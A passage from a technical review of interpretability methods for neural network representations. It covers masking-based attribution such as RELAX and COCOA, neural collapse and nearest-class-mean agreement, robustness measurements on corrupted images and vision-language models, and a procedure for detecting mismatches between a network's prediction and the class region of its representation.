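Suppose an image has two patches. Hiding the first moves the representation in the worked example from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.57. Hiding the second doesn't change the representation. If all four combinations of visible and hidden patches are equally likely, RELAX gives the first patch a score of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 and the second (1 + 0.57)/4 = 0.39. Using the predicted label instead of the similarity in the same formula gives both patches 0.50. RELAX therefore detects a change in the representation that doesn't affect the predicted label. Because the irrelevant patch still scores 0.39, only the differences between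 scores are meaningful.

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image and state that this keeps the error in a pixel's score below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. Their bound, $N \ge -\ln(\delta/2)/(2t^2)$ for an error of $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, requires about 26,500 masks to guarantee this. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees only an error below 0.03 with the same probability, although the errors they measured were much smaller than that.

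The evaluation of RELAX used three versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels and two without (SimCLR and SwAV). In photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the highest-scoring pixel lay on an annotated object in 72.6%, 68.7% and 67.8% of cases respectively. The best gradient-based alternative reached 67.1%, 60.1% and 60.0%. These alternatives were fairly weak baselines because they averaged the gradients of all the representation's coordinates, and gradients with opposite signs cancel. In a user study, 13 people each chose the best explanation for ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and a variant that removes uncertain pixels received 29.

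None of this tests faithfulness to the representation. The participants chose the map that best matched how they would explain the image's important content, which measures plausibility. Agreement with annotated objects has the same problem, because an encoder may well represent the background. RELAX also did better on a measure of how pixel scores relate to a classifier's uncertainty, but that classifier was AlexNet, not one of the networks being explained.

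### Attributing an inner product

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a more direct test of their label-free feature importance. Their inner-product method works with any scoring method $a_i$ that is linear in the function it explains:

$$b_i(x) = a_i(g_x, x), \qquad g_x(\tilde x) = \langle h(x), h(\tilde x)\rangle .$$

If the original scores add up to the output minus a baseline, the new scores add up to $\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$ minus a baseline. For the clean input in the worked example, the sum is 17 minus the baseline.

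The experiments masked the highest-scoring features and measured how far the representation moved, using three encoders trained without labels on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In all three, this moved the representation much farther than masking random features did, and integrated gradients did best of the scoring methods. That is good evidence that the scores identify what the representation depends on, at least under this kind of masking.

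Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared maps from four encoders of handwritten digits, trained respectively to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing parts and classify. The maps for the same image had correlations between 0.31 and 0.44. They conclude that the different tasks do not produce interchangeable representations. This is plausible, but the comparison needs a baseline, because maps from two encoders trained on the same task from different random starts might not agree perfectly either.

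The inner product doesn't change when the representation moves at right angles to $h(x)$, as in the move to (4, 1, 6). Scoring each coordinate separately detects such movement. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains an encoder to reproduce an existing low-dimensional embedding, calculates integrated gradients for each coordinate, and adds up their absolute values for each input feature. A feature that affects only $z_3$ would then receive a score. But the sum doesn't show which way the representation moved, and the separate maps for each coordinate may be hard to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this even in networks designed so that each coordinate would capture one property of an image.

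Other methods start from a similarity but don't use masks. *HiLRP* (2026) computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image, then passes this similarity back through a vision transformer to the pixels. For text, the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which divide the similarity of two texts among pairs of words, one from each text. The exact version requires fine-tuning the model, but an approximate one works with existing models.

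### Learning to predict the mask

Thousands of masks per image take time. Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, train a second network to produce a single mask $m$ for each image, with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). It learns by minimising

$$-\lambda_1 \cos\big(h(x),\, h(m \odot x)\big) + \lambda_2 \lVert m\rVert_1 + B(x),$$

so it tries to keep the masked image's embedding close to the original while leaving as little of the image visible as possible. The term $B$ is meant to discourage half-transparent masks. Once trained, NEM-U took 0.002 seconds per image, compared with 2.05 for RELAX.

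NEM-U and RELAX measure slightly different things. NEM-U looks for a set of pixels that is enough to preserve the embedding, and the order of pixels within the set means little. In every test, across four encoders and two image collections, NEM-U placed a larger share of its total score inside the annotated boxes than RELAX did, but RELAX was better at ranking the pixels inside the boxes highest. NEM-U's masks also depend on its training images, and were much denser after training on one collection than on the other.

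*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) extends this approach to rank pixels. It trains the second network on how well the top $k$ pixels preserve a chosen quantity, with $k$ drawn at random. This quantity can be the similarity of hidden representations, but the experiments used only the probability of the predicted class, so they do not show how well the method explains embeddings. In those experiments, the method outperformed RISE, the masking method on which RELAX is based, with an average score of 0.494 against 0.422 across four classifiers.

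### Towards which class

The similarity between the new representation and the original shows that the representation moved, but not where it moved to. The table below adds a new point, (2, 3, −3), to the worked example. The head predicts A in every row.

| Representation | Cosine similarity to the clean input | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.81 | 60 |
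| (2, 3, 0) | 0.74 | 3.61 | 6.40 | 28 |
| (2, 3, 3) | 0.57 | 4.69 | 3.74 | −8 |
| (2, 3, −3) | 0.57 | 4.69 | 9.27 | 64 |
| (4, 1, 6) | 0.57 | 6.08 | 5.00 | −12 |

RELAX can't distinguish (2, 3, 3) from (2, 3, −3), although only the first is in B's class region. The distance to A's mean doesn't help either, because it is 4.69 for both. One needs the distance to each class mean. With two classes, the difference between the squared distances is enough:

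$$m(\tilde x) = \lVert h(\tilde x)-\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert h(\tilde x)-\mu_A\rVert^2 = 2\langle h(\tilde x),\, \mu_A-\mu_B\rangle + \lVert\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 .$$

A positive margin means the representation is nearer to A's mean. If covering a patch moves the representation to (2, 3, 3), occlusion based on $m$ gives the patch a score of 60 − (−8) = 68. If covering it moves the representation to (2, 3, −3), the score is 60 − 64 = −4. With more than two classes, one can record the nearest mean for each masked copy and compare it with the predicted label.

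The right-hand side is linear in $h$, so $m$ is the difference between two logits of a second head that always chooses the nearest mean. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore explain $m$ without modification. Their explanations describe the encoder together with this second head, whose decisions depend on how one measures distance. RELAX also depends on this choice. For example, dividing $z_3$ by 6 raises the cosine similarity in the last row from 0.57 to 0.97.

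Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, had already built a version of this with cosine similarity. Their method, COCOA, explains

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(h(\tilde x),h(x_c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(h(\tilde x),h(x_v)\big),$$

where $C$ is a set of examples of interest, such as cats, and $F$ is a set for comparison, such as dogs or random training images. They prove that $\gamma$ measures how far the representation points towards the average direction of $C$ and away from that of $F$. With A and B each represented by its mean, $\gamma$ has the same sign as $m$ in every row of the table.

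Lin and colleagues tested whether the scores could answer a question such as which pixels in a picture of a dog make it resemble a cat. They either revealed the highest-scoring pixels first on a blurred copy (insertion) or blurred those pixels first (deletion), and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to the other class. Good scores should produce a high average probability for insertion and a low one for deletion. These are the results with random masks on CIFAR-10 and on X-rays labelled normal or abnormal:

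| Pixel scores | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.406 | 0.407 |
| RELAX | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.433 |
| COCOA | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 0.181 |

RELAX did worse than random because it is designed to find the pixels that keep a dog looking like a dog. When the test concerned the image's own class, RELAX did far better than random on CIFAR-10 (0.630 for insertion, against 0.329) and only slightly worse than COCOA (0.663). But the test judges a method for explaining representations by the output of a linear classifier, so a method gets no credit for detecting changes in the representation that don't affect that output.

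COCOA worked about equally well with any number of examples of interest from 20 upwards, so it doesn't need a fully labelled training set. For classes that form several clusters, *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) describes a method that divides each class into those clusters and compares an input with the centre of each one. The labels of the nearest neighbours also show which class the representation has moved towards.

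*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) also scores input changes, using the distance to a single reference item. Meijer and Bos rank 1,000 masked copies of an input by their cosine distance to the reference, add up the masks in the top tenth, and subtract those in the bottom tenth. They first tried weighting the masks by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001. When they compared a picture of a bee with one of a fly, the bee's wings brought the two closer and its stripes moved them further apart. However, for pairs of photographs the "embedding" was the classifier's 1,000 output probabilities, so this result describes the classifier's output rather than an internal representation. Only their comparisons of photographs with captions used a true embedding, from the model CLIP.

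### Unfamiliar copies

Scoring by the representation still leaves the problem that masked images are unlike those the encoder was trained on. Every representation has a nearest class mean and a set of nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so a photograph covered in black squares will always fall in some class region. If masking moves the representation into B's region, the cause may be the squares themselves rather than the loss of what they cover, and the score would not distinguish the two.

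Meijer and Bos acknowledge this problem but leave the black fill unchanged. In one example, they compared a picture of a car with the caption "a bicycle", and the explanation depended on how much of the picture the masks left visible. It highlighted the wheels when at most a tenth was visible, and the body of the car when between a fifth and nine tenths was visible.

Wickstrøm and colleagues found that filling the hidden parts with random noise instead of zeros made little difference to how often RELAX located the annotated objects. The share of top-scoring pixels on an object changed by at most three percentage points. But noise is also unlike anything in a photograph, so agreement between the two fills doesn't show that either is harmless. A successor to RELAX, *REPEAT* (2024), estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's importance and reports that these estimates are better at detecting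 off-distribution data. They could warn that the image being explained is off-distribution, but they don't check each masked copy.

A simple check is to record each copy's distance from the nearest class mean, as well as which class that is. In the worked example, (2, 3, 3) lies 3.74 from B's mean. If most of B's training examples lie within 1 or 2 of that mean, it is fair to say that covering the patch moved the representation out of A's region, but not that the network now represents the image as a B.

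## Measurements on ordinary and naturally altered inputs

Research on neural collapse comes closest to measuring how often mismatches occur on inputs not chosen or built to cause them. It uses ordinary test images and the nearest-mean rule.

### Neural collapse and the nearest class mean

Papyan and colleagues also observed a fourth property of neural collapse, which concerns the centred class means. The centred mean of class $c$ is $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$, where $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of that class and $\mu_G$ is the mean of all training representations. The centred means become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This is the widest equal spacing possible. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

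Equal lengths and proportional weights are enough to produce the nearest-mean rule. The squared distance from a representation $h$ to a class mean is

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\langle m_c,\, h-\mu_G\rangle + \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ if the centred means are equally long. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest $\langle m_c, h-\mu_G\rangle$. If $w_c = \alpha m_c$ for some positive $\alpha$ and the biases compensate for $\mu_G$, this inner product also determines which logit is largest.

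This argument holds for any $h$, whatever input produced it, so in a fully collapsed network even a photograph covered in black squares couldn't be a mismatch under the nearest-mean rule. The two-class worked example allows mismatches because it is far from collapsed. Its head's weight vectors differ by (2, −1, 0) and its class means by (4, −4, −6). Collapse would make these two differences parallel, but they are 49 degrees apart, mostly because the head does not use $z_3$.

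Real networks only approach the limit. Papyan and colleagues tracked the share of test images that the head and the nearest-mean rule classified differently. This share fell towards zero during training for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on all seven datasets. The means came from the training images, so the share is a fair measure of how often the two classifications differ on new but ordinary inputs.

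The head and the nearest-mean rule can agree on a wrong label. By the end of training, the three ImageNet networks classified only 50% to 64% of test images correctly. When the head misclassifies an image and the nearest-mean rule agrees, the representation also lies in the wrong class's region. Such an image is an error but not a mismatch, and an explanation of its label leaves out nothing about the class region.

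The training conditions favoured collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 epochs on balanced classes, without data augmentation. Two of the ImageNet networks lost test accuracy after reaching near-perfect training accuracy. The ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and the DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4%. Keeping the version with the best test accuracy might therefore give a less collapsed network.

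A low count of disagreements on clean images also doesn't imply a low count on the altered copies that explanation methods use. When the head and the nearest-mean rule almost agree, their boundaries almost coincide, and they give different answers only for representations in the narrow gap between those boundaries. Clean test images mostly lie near a class mean, well away from this gap. An image that masking leaves between classes is more likely to fall in the gap.

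### Earlier layers and language models

The layer matters as well. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, computed class means at each hidden layer $j$ and measured

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ f(x_i) = \arg\min_c \lVert h^j(x_i) - \mu^j_c\rVert \Big\},$$

the share of images for which the nearest mean at that layer differs from the whole network's prediction. They used a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on five image datasets.

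In most cases the disagreement fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. It reached zero well before the last layer on MNIST digits and house numbers, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. So the same image can be a mismatch at one layer of a network and not at another.

These figures are a best case, because Parker and colleagues measured disagreement on the training images, which the networks had learned to classify without error, and chose a squared-error loss partly because it produces more collapse. They leave held-out images to later work. A mismatch in an early layer is also less surprising than one just before the head, because the remaining layers can rearrange the representation before the network outputs a class.

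Language models meet almost none of the conditions under which people expect collapse. A model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier with one class per token. It has far more classes than its representations have coordinates, some classes are much more common than others, and the same text can have several correct continuations. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained such models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, while the models' representations had 64 to 1,024 coordinates.

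On held-out stories, the head and the nearest-mean rule agreed far more often than chance, but chance agreement is only about 0.003%, the rate expected from picking one of 29,233 tokens at random. Agreement generally rose with model size and training. Making models wider sometimes stalled or reversed the rise, but further training overcame this. Models with higher agreement also tended to predict better. Among 21 small models that differed only in training data order, agreement accounted for about half the variation in validation loss.

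Two of the properties that produce the nearest-mean rule held only partly or not at all. The head's weight vectors did not line up with the class means as models grew, and the means remained unequal in length. In the model with the most training, the mean for "wave" was about 40% as far from the overall centre as the average token's mean. When the means differ in length, the term $\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ does not cancel, and the rule favours tokens whose means are close to the centre.

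The meaning of a class region is also less clear here. The mean for "bank" averages every context in which "bank" came next, whether the story was about money or a river. If the class with the nearest mean differs from the predicted class, the mean may simply summarise its class poorly, and the model may not have represented the context as something else. A vote among neighbours would suit such classes better, but Wu and Papyan did not measure one.

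### Corrupted photographs

Camera images can contain noise, blur or fog without anyone deliberately adding them. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) examined how these alterations affect the groups that images form in a network's representation.

HOLE links any two images whose representations are closer than a threshold. Images connected by a chain of links form one component. As the threshold rises, components merge until all the images are in one. HOLE does this in the full representation space, so its groups are free of the distortions of a two-dimensional map.

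For the corruption test they used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Each run took 200 test images, 20 per class, and measured cosine distances in the last encoder layer. Global purity is the share of images whose true class is the most common one in their component. Per-class purity is the share of a class's images that fall in its largest component, averaged over classes. These are averages over three runs, where severity ranges from 1 to 5:

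| Corruption | Severity | Components | Per-class purity | Global purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3% |
| Motion blur | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8% |
| Fog | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0% |

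Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes shatter instead of mixing. The shattering is clear because 128 components is well above the range of 18 to 52 found in ten random draws of clean samples.

The evidence against mixing is weaker, because a component with only one image is always pure. Under the heaviest noise, a class's largest component held about seven of its 20 images. If the ten classes' largest components are all different, they contain 74 images, which leaves 126 images for the other 118 components. Nearly all of those must contain a single image, so global purity could hardly have fallen much, however mixed the remaining components were.

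A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that some mixing did occur. A purity of 0.96 on clean images means that about eight of the 200 were in a component dominated by another class, and 0.95 under heavy noise means about ten were. But nearly 180 clean images shared a component with at least one other image, compared with about 85 noisy ones. Among images that shared a component, the proportion in one dominated by another class therefore rose from under 5% to about 12%.

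The isolated images are more interesting for input-space explanations. Under the heaviest noise, the network still classified about 137 of the 200 images correctly, although at least 110 of the 200 were isolated. Dozens of images must therefore have kept the right label even though their representations had left the main group of their class without joining another class's group. An explanation based on the label would miss this change.

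This result depends partly on how HOLE sets its thresholds. It uses the true labels to choose them, with a score that gives purity 70% of the weight, which favors pure fragments over mixed groups. A higher threshold would attach the isolated images to other images, perhaps from another class. The number of components also depends on the sample. It was 23 for 250 clean images and 464 for 2,000.

The components also contain only corrupted images. If fog had moved every truck to where the clean ships lie, the trucks could still form one pure component. Detecting this would require comparing the corrupted images with the training examples and using each image's predicted class instead of its true one.

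In another test, Athreya and Rosen altered the network instead of the images. They stored the transformer's weights with less precision, a common way to save memory. This too changed the arrangement of the classes more than the labels. Accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%, while the share of each class in a single component fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in the second-to-last layer and from 0.85 to 0.80 in the last.

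### Pictures with the same answer

Wani and colleagues measured movement directly in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their detailed results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest of four Qwen models they tested, on questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They shifted, cropped, rescaled or rotated the images, or pasted on a text box that always named an option the model had not chosen, such as "Answer is C".

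Drift is the cosine distance between the representations of the original and the altered picture. The table gives it as a share of the average distance between unrelated pictures, which was 0.228. Cohen's $d$ is the average drift minus that average distance, in units of standard deviation. A large negative value means that altered pictures stayed much closer to their originals than unrelated pictures are to each other.

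| Alteration | Copies per picture | Copies with a changed answer | Pictures with at least one change | Average drift | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 4.1% | −3.88 |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% | −3.77 |
| Scaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% | −3.50 |
| Scaling and padding | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | −3.63 |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% | 8.8% | −3.52 |
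| Text overlay | 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 77.7% | −0.34 |

At least one of the 24 copies changed the answer for 37.6% of the pictures. That figure depends on how many copies are tried, and only 7.9% of individual copies changed the answer. If each copy had independently had that chance of changing the answer, about 86% of the pictures would have had at least one change, so the changes must be concentrated in a minority of pictures.

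The amount of drift was a poor predictor of whether the answer changed. Text overlays moved the representation 16 times as far as scaling did, but changed the answer only 2.4 times as often. One would expect this if much of the movement is along directions that hardly affect the choice between options.

The 77.7% is an average over all the altered copies, including the 19.2% whose answer changed, so it doesn't measure drift only in copies whose answer stayed the same, although Wani and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. If the copies with changed answers were as far from their originals as unrelated pictures are from each other, the copies with unchanged answers would have an average drift of 0.165, or 72% of the distance between unrelated pictures. If the copies with changed answers instead averaged 0.5, the others would average 0.100, or 44%. Considerable drift with an unchanged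 answer is therefore likely.

The 77.7% also comes from the measurement with the largest effect, in which the model writes its answer freely and the representation is an average over the tokens it wrote. Two replies that choose the same option in different words will therefore have different representations. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions about drift on measurements that free generation doesn't affect. In these, text overlays again moved the representation most, though less than in the free answers. At the last token before the model answers an open question, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.866 for text overlays and 0.989 for translation. When the model had to choose from given options, the similarities for its answer tokens were 0.963 for text overlays and 0.994 for translation.

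The standard deviation of the text-overlay drift was 88.6%, larger than the average. Cosine distances can't be negative, so the distribution must be very lopsided, with many copies that barely drifted and some that drifted a long way. The phrase "approaching the distance between unrelated images" therefore fits the average drift, but probably not the drift of a typical copy.

Distance also doesn't show where a representation went. Wani and colleagues write that text overlays move representations towards regions of unrelated images, but they compared the distances between representations in two kinds of pairs. A copy's representation could move just as far in a direction where no pictures lie, as (2, 3, −3) did in the worked example. A region of unrelated pictures also isn't the class region of another answer. Option B is a bicycle in one question and a red hat in the next, so there is little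 reason to expect the pictures for which B is correct to lie together.

Some of this drift is surely appropriate, because a picture with "Answer is C" pasted on it contains something new that a model able to read should represent. Boxes with random strings changed only 6.4% of answers, and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the effect on answers came from what the text said. When the model had answered correctly and the overlay named a wrong option, it changed its answer only 10.7% of the time.

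Larger models were not reliably more stable. Text overlays changed 20.3% of answers in Gemma-3-4B and 31.6% in Gemma-3-12B. In LLaVA-OneVision, the rate rose from 7.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 8.7% at 7 billion. Among the Qwen models, it was 19.2% at 2 billion parameters, 27.0% at 4 billion and 19.6% at 8 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 34.3%, but its accuracy was oddly low under this scoring method, and Wani and colleagues don't rely on it. Drift also grew with size in the Gemma models.

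### Changing only the head

A mismatch depends on a boundary and a class region, but the examples so far have changed only the inputs. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) moved the boundary instead. They studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to an input that would alter the prediction, such as a slightly higher income on a refused loan application.

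They froze a pretrained encoder, trained several linear heads on it, and searched near each representation for a point with a different label. The search starts at $z_0$ and repeatedly moves towards a higher logit for the runner-up class $k$. With a linear head, each step is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi_\tau\big(z_t + \eta\, w_k\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\Pi_\tau$ pulls the point back if it gets farther than $\tau$ from $z_0$. The search succeeds if the label changes within a fixed number of steps.

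Heads that differed only in their random starting weights gave quite different success rates. For film reviews represented by BERT, the rate varied by 33 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. Across 23 combinations of data and encoder, success rates varied by 6 to 59 points. Accuracy varied by at most three points in all of them except a chest X-ray task, where it varied by 14.

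Every head used the same encoder and training examples, so the class regions stayed the same and only the decision regions changed. The worked example shows how this can create or remove a mismatch. Suppose a new head keeps $2z_1$ as the logit for A but uses $z_2 + z_3$ for B. It still classifies both class means and the clean input correctly. At (2, 3, 3), the logits are now 4 and 6, so the prediction becomes B and the mismatch disappears. At (4, 1, 6), they are 8 and 7, so the mismatch remains. The two heads therefore can't be distinguished by their accuracy on clean images, even though their predictions differ on some altered images.

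Part of the variation in success may come from the search. Each step has length $\eta\lVert w_k\rVert$, so the search moves a shorter distance in the same number of steps when a head has shorter weight vectors, even if the boundary is in the same place. This matters most when Gemou and colleagues vary the penalty on the size of the weights. They found that a stronger penalty changed the average distance to the boundary, and that larger distances went with fewer successes. Multiplying all the weights and biases by a constant doesn't change that distance, so step length can't explain the whole effect. They also report that giving the search more steps hardly changed the ranking of the encoders.

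The comparison between encoders is harder to trust because the search used the same radius $\tau$ for both, and a radius that is large in one representation space can be small in another. On MNIST, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by one point in accuracy and by 65 points in success.

Gemou and colleagues also measure local support, using the distance from a representation to the 20th nearest training example of the target class. Distance to the boundary and local support together predicted the search's success better than distance to the boundary alone, and much better than accuracy. They also checked whether each successful search ended close enough to examples of the new class to count as a supported flip. An unsupported flip changes the label without getting near those examples, which resembles the mismatch in which only the label changes.

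The rate of supported flips followed the overall success rate closely, which suggests that the label and the surrounding examples usually changed together. This is mild evidence against frequent mismatches. But a representation can be close to examples of the new class and still be closer to examples of the old one. Measuring neighbour agreement would have shown whether this happened. The search also edits representations rather than pictures or sentences, and as Gemou and colleagues point out, there may be no plausible input that produces the end point.

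### Movement that training leaves in place

None of these measurements explains why a representation should move at all when somebody adds noise to a picture. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that ordinary training makes some movement unavoidable. The theorem concerns a linear model with two groups of normally distributed inputs, $s$ and $n$:

$$y = \langle w_s, s\rangle + \rho\,\langle w_n, n\rangle + \varepsilon .$$

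Here $s$ is the signal, $n$ is something we would prefer the network to ignore, such as traces of a particular scanner in an X-ray, and $\rho$ is the strength of its relation to the label. An encoder $h$ computes a representation, and a decoder turns it into a prediction. The decoder can magnify differences between representations by at most a factor of $L$.

The best predictor under squared error has to use $n$, because $n$ helps to predict $y$. If $w_n$ has length 1, the prediction changes at a rate of $\rho$ as $n$ moves along $w_n$. The decoder magnifies changes by at most $L$, so the representation must change at a rate of at least $\rho/L$. For small random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the input, this puts a floor under the expected squared drift:

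$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{L^2}\,C,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to the input, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data distribution.

The floor exists but is weak evidence about mismatches, because it comes from movement that the output requires, which an input-space explanation of the output would detect. The theorem doesn't cover movement that leaves the output unchanged. The floor also depends on $L$, since rescaling the representation changes the drift without changing any prediction. Rajput limits the proof to this linear model and reports that the bound is loose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on a small vision transformer.

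Rajput's measurements on real networks are more useful here. Each network's layout score is the average distance between two images of the same class divided by the average distance between class means, so a low score means compact, well-separated classes. The table compares training methods for the small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses images altered to raise the loss. Encoder matching adds a penalty on the distance between an image's representation and that of a noisy copy.

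| Training | Sensitivity to small input changes | Layout score, clean | Layout score, noise of 0.1 | Layout score, noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 | 2.468 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 | 1.892 |
| Encoder matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 | 1.305 |

Adversarial training made the representation more than ten times less sensitive to small changes, but it gave the worst layout on clean images. So a representation can become very stable without its classes becoming better separated, which a drift measurement alone would not have shown. The adversarial results are averages over three runs, and all other figures come from single runs.

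A collapsed network would have a layout score close to zero. The ordinary network's score was above 1, so two images of the same class were on average farther apart than two class means. The network's clean accuracy was about 70%, which is far from the conditions that Papyan and colleagues studied.

A high layout score doesn't necessarily mean that images lie nearer to the wrong mean. Suppose two class means are 1 apart, and each class varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each of 100 coordinates. Two images of the same class are then typically 1.41 apart, which gives a layout score of 1.41. But an image is nearer to the wrong mean only if it deviates from its own mean by more than 0.5, or five standard deviations, in the direction of the other mean, so almost no image would be a mismatch.

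Rajput also measured drift in BERT models when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. In the pretrained models, these paraphrases moved the sentence's representation nearly as far as comparable edits that were not paraphrases. The ratio was 0.86 for DistilBERT (66 million parameters), 0.77 for BERT-base and 0.74 for BERT-large (340 million). The larger models separated meaning from wording only slightly better.

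In BERT-base fine-tuned to classify film reviews, encoder matching reduced paraphrase drift from 0.0375 to 0.0033, but the ratio of paraphrase drift to other drift fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. The representation had become less sensitive to every kind of edit, but hardly any better at distinguishing paraphrases from other changes. Drift in absolute units is therefore easy to misread.

### Which models the evidence covers

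Only three of these studies compared a network's prediction with the class region of the same input:

| Study | Networks | Inputs | Prediction compared with class region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues | VGG, ResNet and DenseNet | Test images | Yes, nearest mean |
| Parker and colleagues | Six-layer network, VGG11, ResNet18 | Training images | Yes, nearest mean at each layer |
| Wu and Papyan | GPT-style models, 3.4 to 205 million parameters | Held-out stories | Yes, nearest mean |
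| Athreya and Rosen | Mainly ViT-B/16, also ResNet-50, BERT-base and others, the largest with over a billion parameters | Clean and corrupted images, news text | No, true labels only |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Altered pictures with questions | No, distances between pictures |
| Gemou and colleagues | Eight pretrained encoders, including BERT, DINOv2 and CLIP, with linear heads | Edited representations | Partly, distance to the new class's examples |
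| Rajput | Small and standard vision transformers, ResNet-18, BERT models up to 340 million parameters, others | Noisy images, paraphrases | No, drift and layout |

The three direct comparisons all applied the nearest-mean rule to unaltered inputs, and their models had at most 205 million parameters. Wani and colleagues studied the largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but their study has no class regions. None of the seven studies counted mismatches on masked photographs or sentences with missing words, the inputs on which occlusion, LIME and SHAP depend.

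## Detecting a mismatch between prediction and representation

Nobody needs new theory to count mismatches on masked photographs or shortened sentences. Someone who has the encoder and the training data can follow a short procedure:

1. Run every training example through the encoder and store its representation with its label.
2. Choose a rule for class regions, such as a majority vote among the ten nearest training examples.
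3. Calculate neighbour agreement for a set of held-out examples, and set a threshold that only a small share of them, say 5%, fall below.
4. Check that the representation of the input to be explained lies in the class region of its predicted label.
5. Alter the input, run the network again, and keep only the copies whose predicted label has not changed.
6. Assign each remaining copy to a class region. Flag it if that region belongs to another class and its neighbour agreement is below the threshold.

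Checking the original input matters because a mismatch may exist before the input is altered. Altered copies that receive a new label are excluded because an ordinary explanation already detects them.

The threshold has to come from held-out data. Neighbour agreement is misleadingly high among training examples, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour and the network has usually learned to classify it correctly. Even a good threshold produces false alarms. If someone harmlessly alters 1,000 different images, the test may still flag up to about 50, so that many flags would not be evidence of mismatches.

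A vote among ten neighbours can also end in a tie. *KG-Neighbor* (2026), which describes a method for mapping embeddings, breaks ties by choosing the class whose neighbours are closer on average. When the neighbours' class differs from the assigned class, it then judges whether the item's content supports one of them, both or neither. If the content supports only the neighbours' class, the assigned label may be wrong. This is a sensible way to follow up a disagreement, but the method finds neighbours on a low-dimensional map, where they may differ from those in the full representation.

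### Deep k-nearest neighbours

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) had already built most of this procedure for another purpose. They wanted to measure how well the training data support a prediction, because a softmax probability can be high for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Wallace and colleagues later used their method to score deleted words.

The method stores the output of every layer for every training example. For a new input $x$, it finds the $k$ training examples with the most similar activations at each layer, by cosine similarity, and collects their labels. The nonconformity of a candidate label $j$ is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label:

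$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j \,\}\big| ,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$.

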